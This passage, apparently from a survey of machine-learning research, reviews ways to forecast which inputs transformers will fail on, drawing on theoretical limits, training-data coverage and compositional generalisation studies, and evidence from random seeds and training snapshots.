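The main objection to these forecasts is that they concern what a transformer can represent, while a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned. For example, Wen and colleagues proved that no one-layer transformer with the usual ways of encoding position can copy every string of up to five symbols drawn from a two-symbol alphabet, but that a two-layer transformer can copy much longer strings. Frontier models have many more layers, yet they still make copying mistakes. Wen and colleagues found that a small trained model combined two methods, one that tracked positions and was unreliable on longer inputs, and another that matched nearby symbols and made mistakes when symbols repeated.

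They then changed how the model encodes position, giving each token a row and a column so that a symbol and its copy share a column. A one-layer model trained on strings of up to 100 symbols then made no errors copying strings more than 1,000 times as long. This result supports their explanation, because the new encoding made the correct method easier to learn. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on copying, with its position encoding unchanged, did not solve the problem.

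Parity raises the same issue. Researchers have constructed transformers that compute it, but training rarely produces one. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains this using average sensitivity, which is the average number of bits in an input that would each change the answer if flipped. For the parity of 20 bits it is 20, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For checking whether all 20 bits are ones it is about 0.00004, because a flip can change the answer only when at least 19 of them are ones. When a transformer computes a highly sensitive function of a long input, tiny changes to its weights ruin the result, so training is unlikely to settle on those weights.

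A short program for a task doesn't guarantee that a transformer will learn it either. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer starts training as a chaotic mixture of many computations and may not easily learn the one that a short program describes. Zhou and colleagues partly anticipated this problem by designing RASP-L without operations that seemed hard to learn, and they don't claim that trained models contain anything like the programs. Huang and colleagues went further by including a learner in their theorem, but that learner is idealised, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the same result for real training.

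Failures can have causes other than the architecture. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) points out that a wrong answer doesn't show that a task is impossible for transformers, and that theoretical limits depend heavily on assumptions about precision, attention and position. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the variation in compositional test results to the combinations chosen for training and testing, whatever the architecture.

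Some newer results account for learning or concern how much written reasoning a task needs. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better guarantee for learning parity with a chain of thought than without one. Amiri and colleagues proved that the chain must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input for parity, multiplication, finding a median and finding a route through a network. Their proof assumes that each attention head reads only one token at a time, but experiments with ordinary transformers on parity gave a similar result. Models trained to write only every second or third step still succeeded on inputs of up to 500 bits, but those that skipped more steps did not. This suggests one reason cutting a model's reasoning short can make it fail a problem it would otherwise solve.

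Another objection is that a worst-case proof shows some inputs must fail but doesn't identify them. Peng and colleagues accept this and describe such results as "mere warnings". They also argue that the proofs assume transformers can do more than they actually can. In the story of Faye and Xavier, the proof allows the most efficient message possible, whereas a real attention head can send only a weighted average. Failures should therefore begin at smaller sizes than the proof requires, but the theory doesn't predict the size at which they begin.

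Copying is the task that comes closest to allowing forecasts for individual inputs. Anyone can count how often a passage repeats in a string before running a model on it, and Wen and colleagues' results suggest that ranking strings by this count would beat chance at predicting which ones the model will fail to copy. It should also beat a ranking by length, because all the strings in their repetition test were equally long.

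## Forecasts from the combinations seen in training

Two models with the same architecture can fail on different tasks if their training data contained different combinations. In Lake and Baroni's SCAN experiments, networks did much better on new combinations with "jump" when the training set included a few other "jump" combinations. A forecaster who has the training set can therefore look for combinations missing from it. But nearly every new input is missing in some sense, so the forecaster also needs a rule for deciding which gaps matter.

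### Missing structures in programs

*Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard* (Bogin et al., 2022) studied models that translate English questions into short programs. The researchers fine-tuned four older language models on many training and test splits of five datasets, and always tested them on programs absent from training. The four models either all succeeded or all failed on 75% to 87% of the test questions, depending on the dataset. If each model's errors had fallen at random, the figure would have been 16% to 57%. A question's difficulty therefore depended much more on the question and the training data than on the model.

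Their rule checks for small pieces of a program that never occurred in training. One test question asked whether it is true that either dogs outnumber white animals or there is a dog. Its program has "exists" directly under "or", a pair missing from the training programs. All four models translated the first part correctly, then wrote another symbol in place of "exists".

A missing piece matters less if the training data contain a similar one. The rule treats two symbols as similar if they occur next to the same other symbols. In one example, "exists" and "most" have all the same symbols above them and half the same symbols below them, so their similarity is the average of 100% and 50%, or 0.75. If "or" occurs above "most" in training, the missing pair of "or" and "exists" scores 0.75. A pair that did occur in training scores 1. The forecast for a whole program is the score of its least familiar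 piece:

easiness = min over pieces s of the program [ max over pieces s′ in training of similarity(s, s′) ]

The table compares the ROC AUC of this rule, using pieces of up to four symbols, with two simpler forecasts.

| Dataset | Missing pieces | Missing pairs of consecutive symbols | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVR (questions about images) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Overnight, generated questions | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
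| Overnight, questions written by people | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Schema2QA (questions about people) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| ATIS (questions about flights) | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Program length was no better than guessing. But Bogin and colleagues pooled the questions from all divisions of a dataset, so these figures may partly reflect how well the rule separates hard divisions from easy ones.

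They also tested the rule more strictly by using it to design new divisions that should be hard for models. When they removed a whole set of similar pieces from the training data, average accuracy was 20% on COVR and 8% on Overnight, compared with 95% and 54% on ordinary divisions. When they removed only half of the set, accuracy was 93% and 39%. This supports the idea that a missing piece lowers accuracy mainly when the training data contains nothing similar.

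The rule needs the correct program, so it is more useful to a developer with a set of solved test questions than to a user with a new question. It also doesn't account for how the question is worded, which may be why it did worst on Overnight questions written by people.

### Functional equivalence and coverage

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) replaced this rule of thumb with an exact definition in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. They asked which new inputs a model could get right purely by pattern matching, which they defined as swapping input pieces that behaved identically in training.

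In an invented example, each input has a relation, a person and a question. The relation and person identify someone else, and the answer is a fact about that second person. John's mother, Mary's sister and Ahmed's boss are all Helen, but the model is given only the inputs and final answers, which never include Helen's name.

| Input | Answer | Seen in training? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| mother, John, profession | doctor | Yes | Yes |
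| sister, Mary, profession | doctor | Yes | Yes |
| mother, John, birthplace | Leeds | Yes | Yes |
| boss, Ahmed, age | 52 | Yes | Yes |
| sister, Mary, birthplace | Leeds | No | Yes |
| boss, Ahmed, birthplace | Leeds | No | No |

The forecast takes three steps:

1. Find pieces of input that are functionally equivalent, meaning that they share at least one context in training and give the same answer in every context they share. "Mother, John" and "sister, Mary" share the context "profession" and both give "doctor", so they qualify.
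2. Draw a graph in which every possible input is a point, and connect two inputs if swapping equivalent pieces turns one into the other. This substitution graph connects "sister, Mary, birthplace" to "mother, John, birthplace".
3. Mark every input that a chain of connections links to a training input. These inputs are the coverage of the training set.

The fifth input is covered because one swap turns it into the third, but the sixth is not covered because "boss, Ahmed" shares no context with any other pair. Many researchers would still count both as in-distribution, since the training data include examples that rely on who Ahmed's boss is and others that rely on where Helen was born.

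One shared answer is weak evidence, because two different people can both be doctors. Chang and colleagues therefore define k-coverage, which treats two pieces as equivalent only if they share at least k contexts and agree in all of them. If the training data also gave the same employer for John's mother and Mary's sister, the fifth input would be in 2-coverage. The forecast depends only on the training set, so it is the same for every architecture.

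### How much evidence models need

To test this, Chang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on inputs of three tokens drawn from a set of 50. Each model had to look up the first two tokens in one table, then look up the result and the third token in another. The tables were random, so the models could not use regularities such as 3 + 5 being the same as 5 + 3.

With 5,000 training examples, every test question made of familiar look-ups was already in 1-coverage, but the models still got some of them wrong, so they needed more evidence than one shared context. In a run with 10,000 examples, the researchers grouped the questions by the highest k at which each was covered. Models learned the high-k questions much sooner than the low-k ones, which still lagged behind after long training. With about 20,000 examples, the models went abruptly from failing on new combinations to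 getting all of them right.

Accuracy on uncovered questions stayed at chance, about 1 in 50. This is weak evidence for the theory, because each uncovered question required a random table entry that never appeared in training, so no learner could have known the answer. The relationship between k and accuracy is better evidence, because the data were enough to answer every covered question.

They also proved how much data a learner needs if it relies only on k-coverage. For two look-ups and n different tokens, the number of training examples has to grow roughly as

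N ∝ n^c, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k increases. The measured exponents were 2.13, 2.26 and 2.28 for GPT-2 models with 68 million, 96 million and 1.5 billion parameters. At 2.26, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the data needed by 4.8. Larger models did not need less data, and Mamba's exponent also fell within the predicted range. Since the theorem allows any exponent from 2 to 2.5, these measurements are only a moderately strong test of it. For three look-ups, which the theorem doesn't cover, the exponents were between 2.5 and 2.61.

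### Variables that act along two paths

The definition of coverage also led to a forecast of a new kind of failure. Suppose the third part of the input is "How much older is she than the person named?" For "mother, John", the answer depends on John twice, once to identify Helen and once to subtract his age from hers. Helen might be 25 years older than John but only 3 years older than Mary, so "mother, John" and "sister, Mary" are no longer interchangeable, although both still identify Helen. Two descriptions of Helen can be safely swapped only if they name the same person.

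Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. They predicted that models would have difficulty with such tasks and would not form a single internal representation of the intermediate result (here, Helen). In their experiments, both look-ups depended on the second token. GPT-2 did not fully learn the task even with 50,000 training examples, out of roughly 61,000 possible combinations of familiar look-ups. Neither a model with 1.5 billion parameters nor Mamba did noticeably better. After 36,000 passes through the data, one GPT-2 model reached 96% accuracy, but it still represented the same intermediate result differently depending on the second token.

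Training the models to write the intermediate result before the answer, as in a chain of thought, reduced the data needed. For three look-ups, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the number of tokens multiplied the data needed by 3.4 instead of 6. Tasks with two, three and five look-ups then had nearly the same exponent. On tasks with path ambiguity, accuracy improved but stayed below 100% under conditions in which models mastered the ordinary two-step task. In the example, a model that has written "Helen" still has to go back to John for his age.

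### The reversal curse

The reversal curse is a model's failure to recall a fact in the reverse of the order it learned. After training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'", a model may be unable to say who directed "A Journey through Time". According to Chang and colleagues, coverage predicts this failure because the forward sentence gives no evidence that any part of the reversed sentence is equivalent to something familiar. Other researchers had already reported the curse, so Chang and colleagues were explaining a known result.

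A simpler way to forecast failures is to check what the model had to predict in training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that when a sentence names the director before the film, a model that reads from left to right learns to predict the film from the director but gets no direct practice at predicting the director from the film. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training only on forward facts leaves the weights that would store the reverse facts at zero.

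Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this explanation directly. One of their datasets had 39,800 statements covering both directions of nearly every fact, plus 200 facts stated only in the forward direction. Small models trained on it to predict the next word got almost none of those 200 right in reverse, despite thousands of examples showing that the relations were reversible. Gemma 3 (4B), a pretrained model, also scored close to zero on similar tests with invented words and fictional celebrities.

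They then hid words in the training sentences and had models fill them in, using two versions of this method. The table gives the percent accuracy on the reversed facts.

| Dataset | BERT-style model | Next-word model with hidden words in its prompt | Either model, if the first name is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract facts | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Invented words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

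The last column gives a rule for forecasting. If training never requires a model to predict Daphne Barrington from her film, the model will fail the reversed question. Including that kind of prediction in training doesn't guarantee success, since the models still missed many reversed facts when it was included. The rule applies only to facts learned in training, because models are much more flexible with facts stated in the prompt.

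### Composition equivalence

The experiments on coverage used new inputs but kept the task the same. Pruthi and colleagues changed the task by putting familiar operations in a new order. Their small transformers had to apply a given list of operations to a string of letters. Some models wrote every intermediate string, while "direct" models gave only the final one.

Applying the same steps in a different order sometimes produces the same result. Sorting "banjoe" alphabetically and then keeping only the vowels gives "aeo", and so does keeping the vowels first and then sorting. These two sequences are composition equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input. But moving every letter one place forward in the alphabet and then keeping only the vowels turns "banjoe" into "o", and the reverse order gives "bpf".

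Pruthi and colleagues varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in the training set. For direct models and sequences of six operations, the results were:

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | 0% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen sequences | 0.4% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 44.9% | 78.2% |

Accuracy on unseen orders also fell to zero in a second dataset, where each operation replaced letters according to a random table and no two orders were equivalent. The same models were at least 90% accurate on new strings when they had trained on the order. When the researchers added an operation that does nothing, which can go anywhere in a sequence without changing the result, accuracy on unseen sequences became nearly perfect. The number of layers can't explain this difference, because the architecture was the same.

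These results show how a benchmark can overstate a model's ability to handle new combinations. Researchers often withhold a random fifth of the sequences from training and treat them as unseen. If most of those have an equivalent in training, a model can score well by recognising that a new sequence belongs to a familiar group and reusing what it learned for that group. Models learned to do this once training included four or five members of a group, but they did not learn to work out a result that no training sequence produced.

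Test sequences that are only partly equivalent to training sequences can still distort a test. The researchers counted two sequences as equivalent if they gave the same output on at least 1% of random strings. When they raised this threshold to 95%, accuracy on the supposedly separate test set was 84%, because many test sequences now had partners in the training set that matched them on fewer than 95% of strings.

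They also looked for this effect in Llama 3 (8B), using LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with several human solutions to each. The model had to predict a program's output for a given input. The researchers used nine problems with six solutions each. They included four solutions per problem in the fine-tuning data for none, five or all nine of the problems, then tested the model on solutions it had not seen. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other solutions to the same problems, but very little otherwise. Replacing the function names with random strings didn't remove the effect, so the model was not just associating names with outputs.

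This test is less controlled than the others. Solutions to the same problem may share code as well as results, and the researchers could not control the solutions' length or structure. They don't claim that equivalence is the only cause. Based on the finding, a forecaster could still expect lower accuracy on programs that do something new than on new versions of familiar programs.

### Module coverage

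Models that wrote out every step handled new orders almost perfectly, whether or not these had equivalents in training. They did worse when familiar operations turned up in unfamiliar places. Pruthi and colleagues use the term module coverage for how well the training data represent each operation in each position and next to each other operation. For positions, they measure the mismatch between training and test data with

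D = average over positions of Σ P_test(f) × ln( P_test(f) / P_train(f) )

where P(f) is the share of sequences with operation f in that position and the sum runs over all operations. D is zero if the shares are the same in training and testing. Suppose the first operation is "sort" in 90% of training sequences and "shift" in the other 10%, with the shares reversed in the test. The mismatch at that position is then 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76.

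Accuracy fell steadily as D rose, both for direct models and for models that wrote out their steps. Some direct models failed mainly on sequences that began with the do-nothing operation. Models also made errors on sequences much shorter or longer than those in training, partly because operations appeared in positions where they had rarely occurred during training.

Step-by-step models sometimes reached the right final answer through wrong intermediate ones. This happened when the dataset contained equivalent sequences, but not with random letter tables. A correct final answer therefore did not prove that a model had carried out the steps in order.

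### Fair and unfair tests

Some of these failures are due more to the test than to the model. Geiger, Cases and colleagues argued in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that a test of generalisation is fair only if the training data are sufficient to support that generalisation. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts applied this standard when they criticised the training data in COGS.

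By the same standard, the uncovered questions with random look-up tables are unfair, and so is the question about the birthplace of Ahmed's boss, since nothing in the training data shows that the boss is Helen rather than some other 52-year-old. The reversal tests are fairer, because the training data include each fact and many examples of the same relations in reverse.

Pruthi and colleagues' direct models are harder to judge. Their training never included an operation applied by itself, and with the random letter tables they failed at every sequence length except the one they had trained on. They had probably not learned the separate operations. If so, their zero accuracy doesn't show that a model can learn separate operations and still fail to combine them.

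When the training data don't determine the answer to a question, predicting that a model will fail on it is easy and usually correct. Any forecast that detects missing information will therefore get a high ROC AUC on a test set with many such questions, even if it doesn't identify which of the answerable questions the model will get wrong.

### Larger models and undisclosed data

Counting combinations is also possible for some large models with public training data. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, did this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using the 400 million captioned images in its training set. For each pair of words a and b, they calculated

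PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

This measure compares how often two words appear in the same caption with how often they would by chance. If each word appears in 1% of captions, they would appear together by chance in 0.01%. If they appear together in 0.1%, the ratio is 10. Dividing by the frequency of each word helps distinguish unusual pairs from pairs that are uncommon only because their words are rare, and rare words would be hard to recognise in any pair.

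They then generated 200,000 images containing pairs of objects and asked CLIP to identify one of the two. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the most closely associated 5% of pairs than for the least associated 5%, and its correlation with PMI was 0.97. The generated images of unusual pairs may also have been stranger, but there was still a 10-point gap when they pasted a small picture of an unrelated object onto real photographs.

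The correlation is with average accuracy, so PMI helps predict which kinds of image will cause more errors, but it is a poor guide to whether CLIP will fail on a particular image. Based on the published gap, a forecaster who rated the bottom 5% of pairs as risky and the top 5% as safe would score a ROC AUC of only about 0.57 on those two groups.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its currency, appeared together in the training data of OLMo, an open model. These counts had a correlation of 0.82 with how well a simple linear formula captured the model's internal handling of such facts. The study did not use the counts to predict the model's errors on new combinations.

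Developers of the leading models don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't apply these methods directly. They can sometimes use a public dataset instead. Qu and Xie found that their counts from a public dataset also predicted the accuracy of a question-answering model built on OpenAI's version of CLIP, whose training data are not public. But that dataset was designed to imitate OpenAI's, and such a close substitute rarely exists for a language model's training data.

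Even with the data, calculating coverage for ordinary text would be impractical. The substitution graph has 125,000 points for three tokens from a set of 50, but it would have about 10⁴⁷ for ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Chang and colleagues also define coverage only for inputs of a fixed length with a single correct next token, and tested it only on models trained from scratch on artificial tasks. For a large model, a forecaster would have to choose a few relevant combinations and count those, as Qu and Xie did with pairs of objects.

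## Forecasts from training runs

Two models with the same architecture and training data can fail on different inputs. Training starts from random weights and presents the examples in a random order, and a number called the random seed determines both. If more than one rule fits the training data, the seed can affect which rule a model learns. Researchers have tried to forecast the rule from a training run's settings, snapshots saved during the run, and the finished model's internals.

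### Two rules for bracket strings

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to answer yes or no to strings of up to 40 brackets. Two rules fit the training data:

- **Counting:** answer yes if the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- **Nesting:** answer yes if the counts are equal and, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

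Both rules answer yes to "(())" and no to "((()", so strings like these can't show which rule a model has learned. The string "())(" can:

| | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| More closing than opening? | No | No | Yes | No |

The answer is yes under the counting rule, because the counts are equal at the end, but no under the nesting rule, because of the third bracket. Li and colleagues kept all strings on which the two rules disagree out of the training data and tested the models on 1,000 of them. They scored the answers by the nesting rule, so a model that always counted would get 0% and one that always checked the nesting would get 100%. On ordinary strings, every model was at least 99% accurate.

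The training data don't settle which rule is right, so a model that answers by counting hasn't really failed. But the experiment is a good test of forecasting, because anyone who knows a model's rule can predict its answer to every unusual string.

### Depth, weight decay and random seed

The models had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer. Li and colleagues also varied the weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's weights towards zero during training. They trained 15 models with each combination of settings, using five sets of starting weights and three data orders.

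| Layers | Models trained | Always used the counting rule | At least 90% of answers fitted the nesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

Most of the other two-layer models leaned towards nesting, while the three-layer models varied widely. A forecast that deeper models would favour the more complex rule would therefore have held for the step from one layer to two, but not from two to three. Weight decay made counting more common in models with one or three layers, but nesting more common in those with two. The number of heads made no significant difference.

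Changing only the seed for the starting weights, or only the seed for the data order, often moved a model's score on the unusual strings by 10 points or more, and in the most extreme cases by over 90.

### A leftover shortcut

Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 used neither rule on the unusual strings. They answered yes if the string began with an opening bracket and no if it began with a closing one. On ordinary strings, this shortcut would get every "yes" string right but only half of the "no" strings, for 75% accuracy. The models scored at least 99% on those strings, so they must have used a more accurate method there.

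Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut comes from a circuit that the model needed early in training and later learned to suppress only on ordinary inputs. Many one-layer models that ended up counting had earlier scored about 55% on the unusual strings, the score the shortcut would give. All the one-layer models trained with weight decay ended up counting, which fits the explanation because weight decay tends to remove components that no longer help. But the researchers did not locate the circuit and could check individual answers at only five points in training.

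A mistake that has disappeared from ordinary tests might return on unusual inputs. A forecaster could look for such mistakes in snapshots of the model saved early in training.

### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

The models gave their answer at a marker after the last bracket, where each attention head gives a weight to every earlier token. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose weights separated violations, the places where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, from the rest of the string. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both kinds of position. The answer is no under both rules for all of those strings, so researchers can find such a head without testing the model on any string where the rules differ.

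The forecast was that a model with at least one hierarchical head would use the nesting rule. The counting rule needs only the two totals, so a model that uses it has no obvious reason to track violations. Among the models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on most of the unusual strings. About a third of the models that followed the rule had no hierarchical head, so the forecast missed them. No one-layer model had a hierarchical head.

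Li and colleagues then tested several forecasts on held-out models. The table gives each forecast's ROC AUC for picking out the models that used the nesting rule.

| Basis of the forecast | Held-out models, familiar settings | Held-out models, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

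The training settings gave the best forecast when the forecaster had already seen other models with the same settings. For a new combination of depth and weight decay, the settings were little better than guessing, but the attention patterns were still useful. General statistics, such as how much weight a head gives to the end of the string, gave slightly better forecasts than the hierarchical heads. A forecaster could therefore have done well without the idea of tracking violations, although that idea makes the forecast easier to understand.

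### Forming questions in English

The second test used 79 transformers that turned statements into questions. An ordinary example is "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", which becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the one in the main clause, because they are the same word. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", they are different. Moving the main-clause auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

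These models differed essentially only in their seeds, so their settings were useless for forecasting. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads in the first three layers that gave substantial weight to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model began its question. Of the models, 59 had such a head and 20 did not. The published results imply that about 45 of the 59 used the main-clause rule on the unusual sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20. The ROC AUC was 0.76.

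### Disabling the predictive heads

Li and colleagues next tested whether the hierarchical heads helped the bracket models apply the nesting rule. They made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens, which removed the patterns but left the rest of the model unchanged. The effect depended on what kind of hierarchical head the model had on the unusual strings:

- Violation-detecting heads always give more weight to violations. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule less often after the ablation, as one would expect if the heads helped.
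- Sign-matching heads give more weight to violations only if the string ends with more closing than opening brackets, and otherwise favour the other positions. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule more often after the ablation.

A model with a sign-matching head is therefore more likely to have learned the nesting rule, even though the head makes the model worse at applying it. Disabling one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions. The heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or they may malfunction on unusual strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings consistently favoured violations on the unusual ones.

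The ablation lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 points on average, but had large effects on the unusual ones. Across models, the two effects correlated at 0.24. So a researcher who disables a component and sees no harm on ordinary inputs can't conclude that it is unimportant on other inputs.

The reversal didn't occur in the question-forming models. Disabling their predictive heads changed accuracy on the unusual sentences by less than one percentage point on average. The heads still predicted which rule a model would use, so a component can be useful for forecasting whether it helps, hinders or does neither.

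### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning

Developers often pretrain a model on general data and then fine-tune it on a narrower task. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found that the pretraining seed can affect which new combinations a model handles after fine-tuning. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified cities only by code numbers, so a model had to infer the cities' locations.

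The researchers then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test questions mixed cities from the two groups. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although all the models had finished pretraining with similar loss (a measure of prediction error). Only 15 models scored 30% or more.

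Pretraining loss was a poor way to find those 15. The tenth of models with the lowest loss included two of them, about what random selection would give. Accuracy on unmixed questions didn't help much either, because many models that failed the mixed questions did very well on the unmixed ones. A linear probe applied before fine-tuning did better, but its top tenth included only seven of the 15.

Yang and Park also tried to limit how quickly fine-tuning could change a model's internal representation of the cities. Models with poor representations then had trouble learning even the ordinary questions. Accuracy on ordinary questions became a somewhat better predictor of accuracy on mixed questions, with the correlation rising from 0.51 to 0.67.

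To test whether the representations caused the differences, the researchers added each city's true coordinates to the residual stream. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%, while adding shuffled coordinates didn't help. This is good evidence that an accurate internal map helps, but the researchers found no single property of the models' own maps that reliably predicted success.

Seeds also mattered in small language models. Yang and Park took ten versions of Pythia-160M and ten of Pythia-410M, with only the seed differing within each size, and fine-tuned them on facts about invented people and places. On new questions that required combining two facts, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% for the smaller model and from 30% to 54% for the larger one.

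### The loss landscape

An older approach compares the weights of finished models. In a loss landscape, a model's weights are a location and its loss is the height of the ground there. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, used this idea to study copies of BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned with different seeds.

One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not. Some copies relied on shared words and tended to accept both. All the copies did similarly well on ordinary examples, so only specially designed examples exposed the shortcut.

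Juneja and colleagues mixed the weights of two models, A and B, in different proportions and measured the loss of each mixture on ordinary examples. The barrier between the models is

barrier = max over α of [ L(αA + (1 − α)B) − (αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B)) ]

where L is the loss and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of A in the mixture. If both models have a loss of 0.4 and an equal mixture has a loss of 0.7, for example, the barrier is at least 0.3. Their final measure was the largest barrier on any part of the line between the two models.

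The models fell into two groups, with low barriers within each group and high barriers between them. One group relied on words shared by the two sentences. The larger group was more sensitive to grammar but tended to accept the second sentence if it appeared as a grammatical unit inside the first, even when it didn't follow from it. A model's group therefore helped to predict the kind of mistake it would make. Sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss rises around a model and which some researchers have linked to poor generalisation, was a much worse predictor. The groups also predicted mistakes on a second task, recognising questions with the same meaning.

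A forecaster needs many training runs to find the groups, and must test some models on unusual inputs to learn what each group does. The groups also differed in accuracy on ordinary examples, so a simpler test may provide some of the same information.

### The order in which skills appear

Studies of larger models have looked at when skills appear in pretraining. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested snapshots of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. One composite task, turning "run" into "RUNNING", combines changing the verb form with writing in capitals. The study recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy, such as 80%.

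The composite skill appeared no earlier than either of its parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one part in 19, and before both in three. Those three all involved finding a first letter, and the task design may be partly responsible. The simple version asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composite versions use a single word, which could be easier.

Different models learned skills in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. A developer could therefore use an earlier model to forecast roughly which skills a new one will learn first. The 0.81 figure is based on when each model reached the same accuracy on a task. When Liu and colleagues instead used the point at which each model reached 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50.

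The researchers also predicted how accuracy on a composite task would change during training, without using any scores from that task. They averaged a model's internal activity on each task and assumed that tasks with similar averages would improve in similar ways. The table gives the range of results across nine models.

| Tasks used to make the prediction | Squared correlation with actual accuracy | Average error, in percentage points |
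|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks and other composite tasks | 0.68 to 0.84 | 7 to 20 |
| Simple tasks only | 0.49 to 0.86 | 19 to 32 |

The correlation measures whether the predicted curve rises at the right time, but not how high it is. Predictions from simple tasks often had the right shape but large average errors. For the largest model, leaving out the other composite tasks raised the correlation from 0.84 to 0.86 but also raised the error from 10 points to 24.

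Two features of the method limit its use for predicting failures. It measures internal activity only on prompts that the model answers correctly, so someone must already have run a model on the composite task. The researchers also excluded tasks on which accuracy barely changed, which left predictions for only 26 of the 38 composite tasks. Most of the excluded tasks required reversing a word, and models nearly always failed them, so the predictions left out the clearest failures.

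### Phases shared by different architectures

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, looked at predictions of individual words instead of tasks. They examined 1,418 snapshots of transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models (a modern kind of recurrent network). For each word in a large set of new sentences, they tried to predict the probability a model would give it from three measures:

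- how common the word is
- how often it follows the previous four words in the training data
- how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it

All the models went through the same three phases. At first, their predictions increasingly followed the frequency of individual words. Word frequency then mattered less as five-word sequences became more important, and finally the balance stabilized. At their best, the three measures explained 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions, depending on the model. After the earliest training steps, they always explained at least half.

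A forecaster can therefore expect a model early in training to favour common words and phrases even where they are wrong, whatever its architecture. This extends the argument from next-word training by suggesting when the effects of that training will be strongest. But Michaelov and colleagues did not use the phases to predict particular errors, and their Mamba and RWKV models were small.

Larger models may also differ less from seed to seed. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes an experiment in which Fehlauer and colleagues compared the predictions of Pythia models with different starting weights. The predictions converged early in training, diverged, and then slowly converged again, especially in larger models. This doesn't show that large models will agree on unusual inputs. Li and colleagues' bracket models all gave nearly the same answers to ordinary strings, and Yang and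 Park's ten larger Pythia models differed more on new combinations than the ten smaller ones.

### How early a forecast is possible

Before training, a developer can predict a good deal from earlier runs with similar settings, including roughly the order in which skills will appear. The effect of the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the data order, is much harder to predict. Yang and Park recombined the starting weights and data orders of ten runs. A run's original score did not predict the scores of new runs that reused only its starting weights or only its data order. A developer therefore can't expect starting weights that did well once to do well again when the data is reshuffled.

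Snapshots from training can reveal a rule as it forms, but a model may change its rule after its ordinary accuracy has stopped improving. Bracket models that settled on nesting often did so long after they had mastered the ordinary strings. Only 53% of the models settled clearly on either counting or nesting. Juneja and colleagues found that models near the edge of the group that relied on shared words sometimes drifted into the larger group, while those near the centre became more firmly fixed. The researchers suggest that developers could forecast a model's final shortcuts early in training, but leave this to future work.

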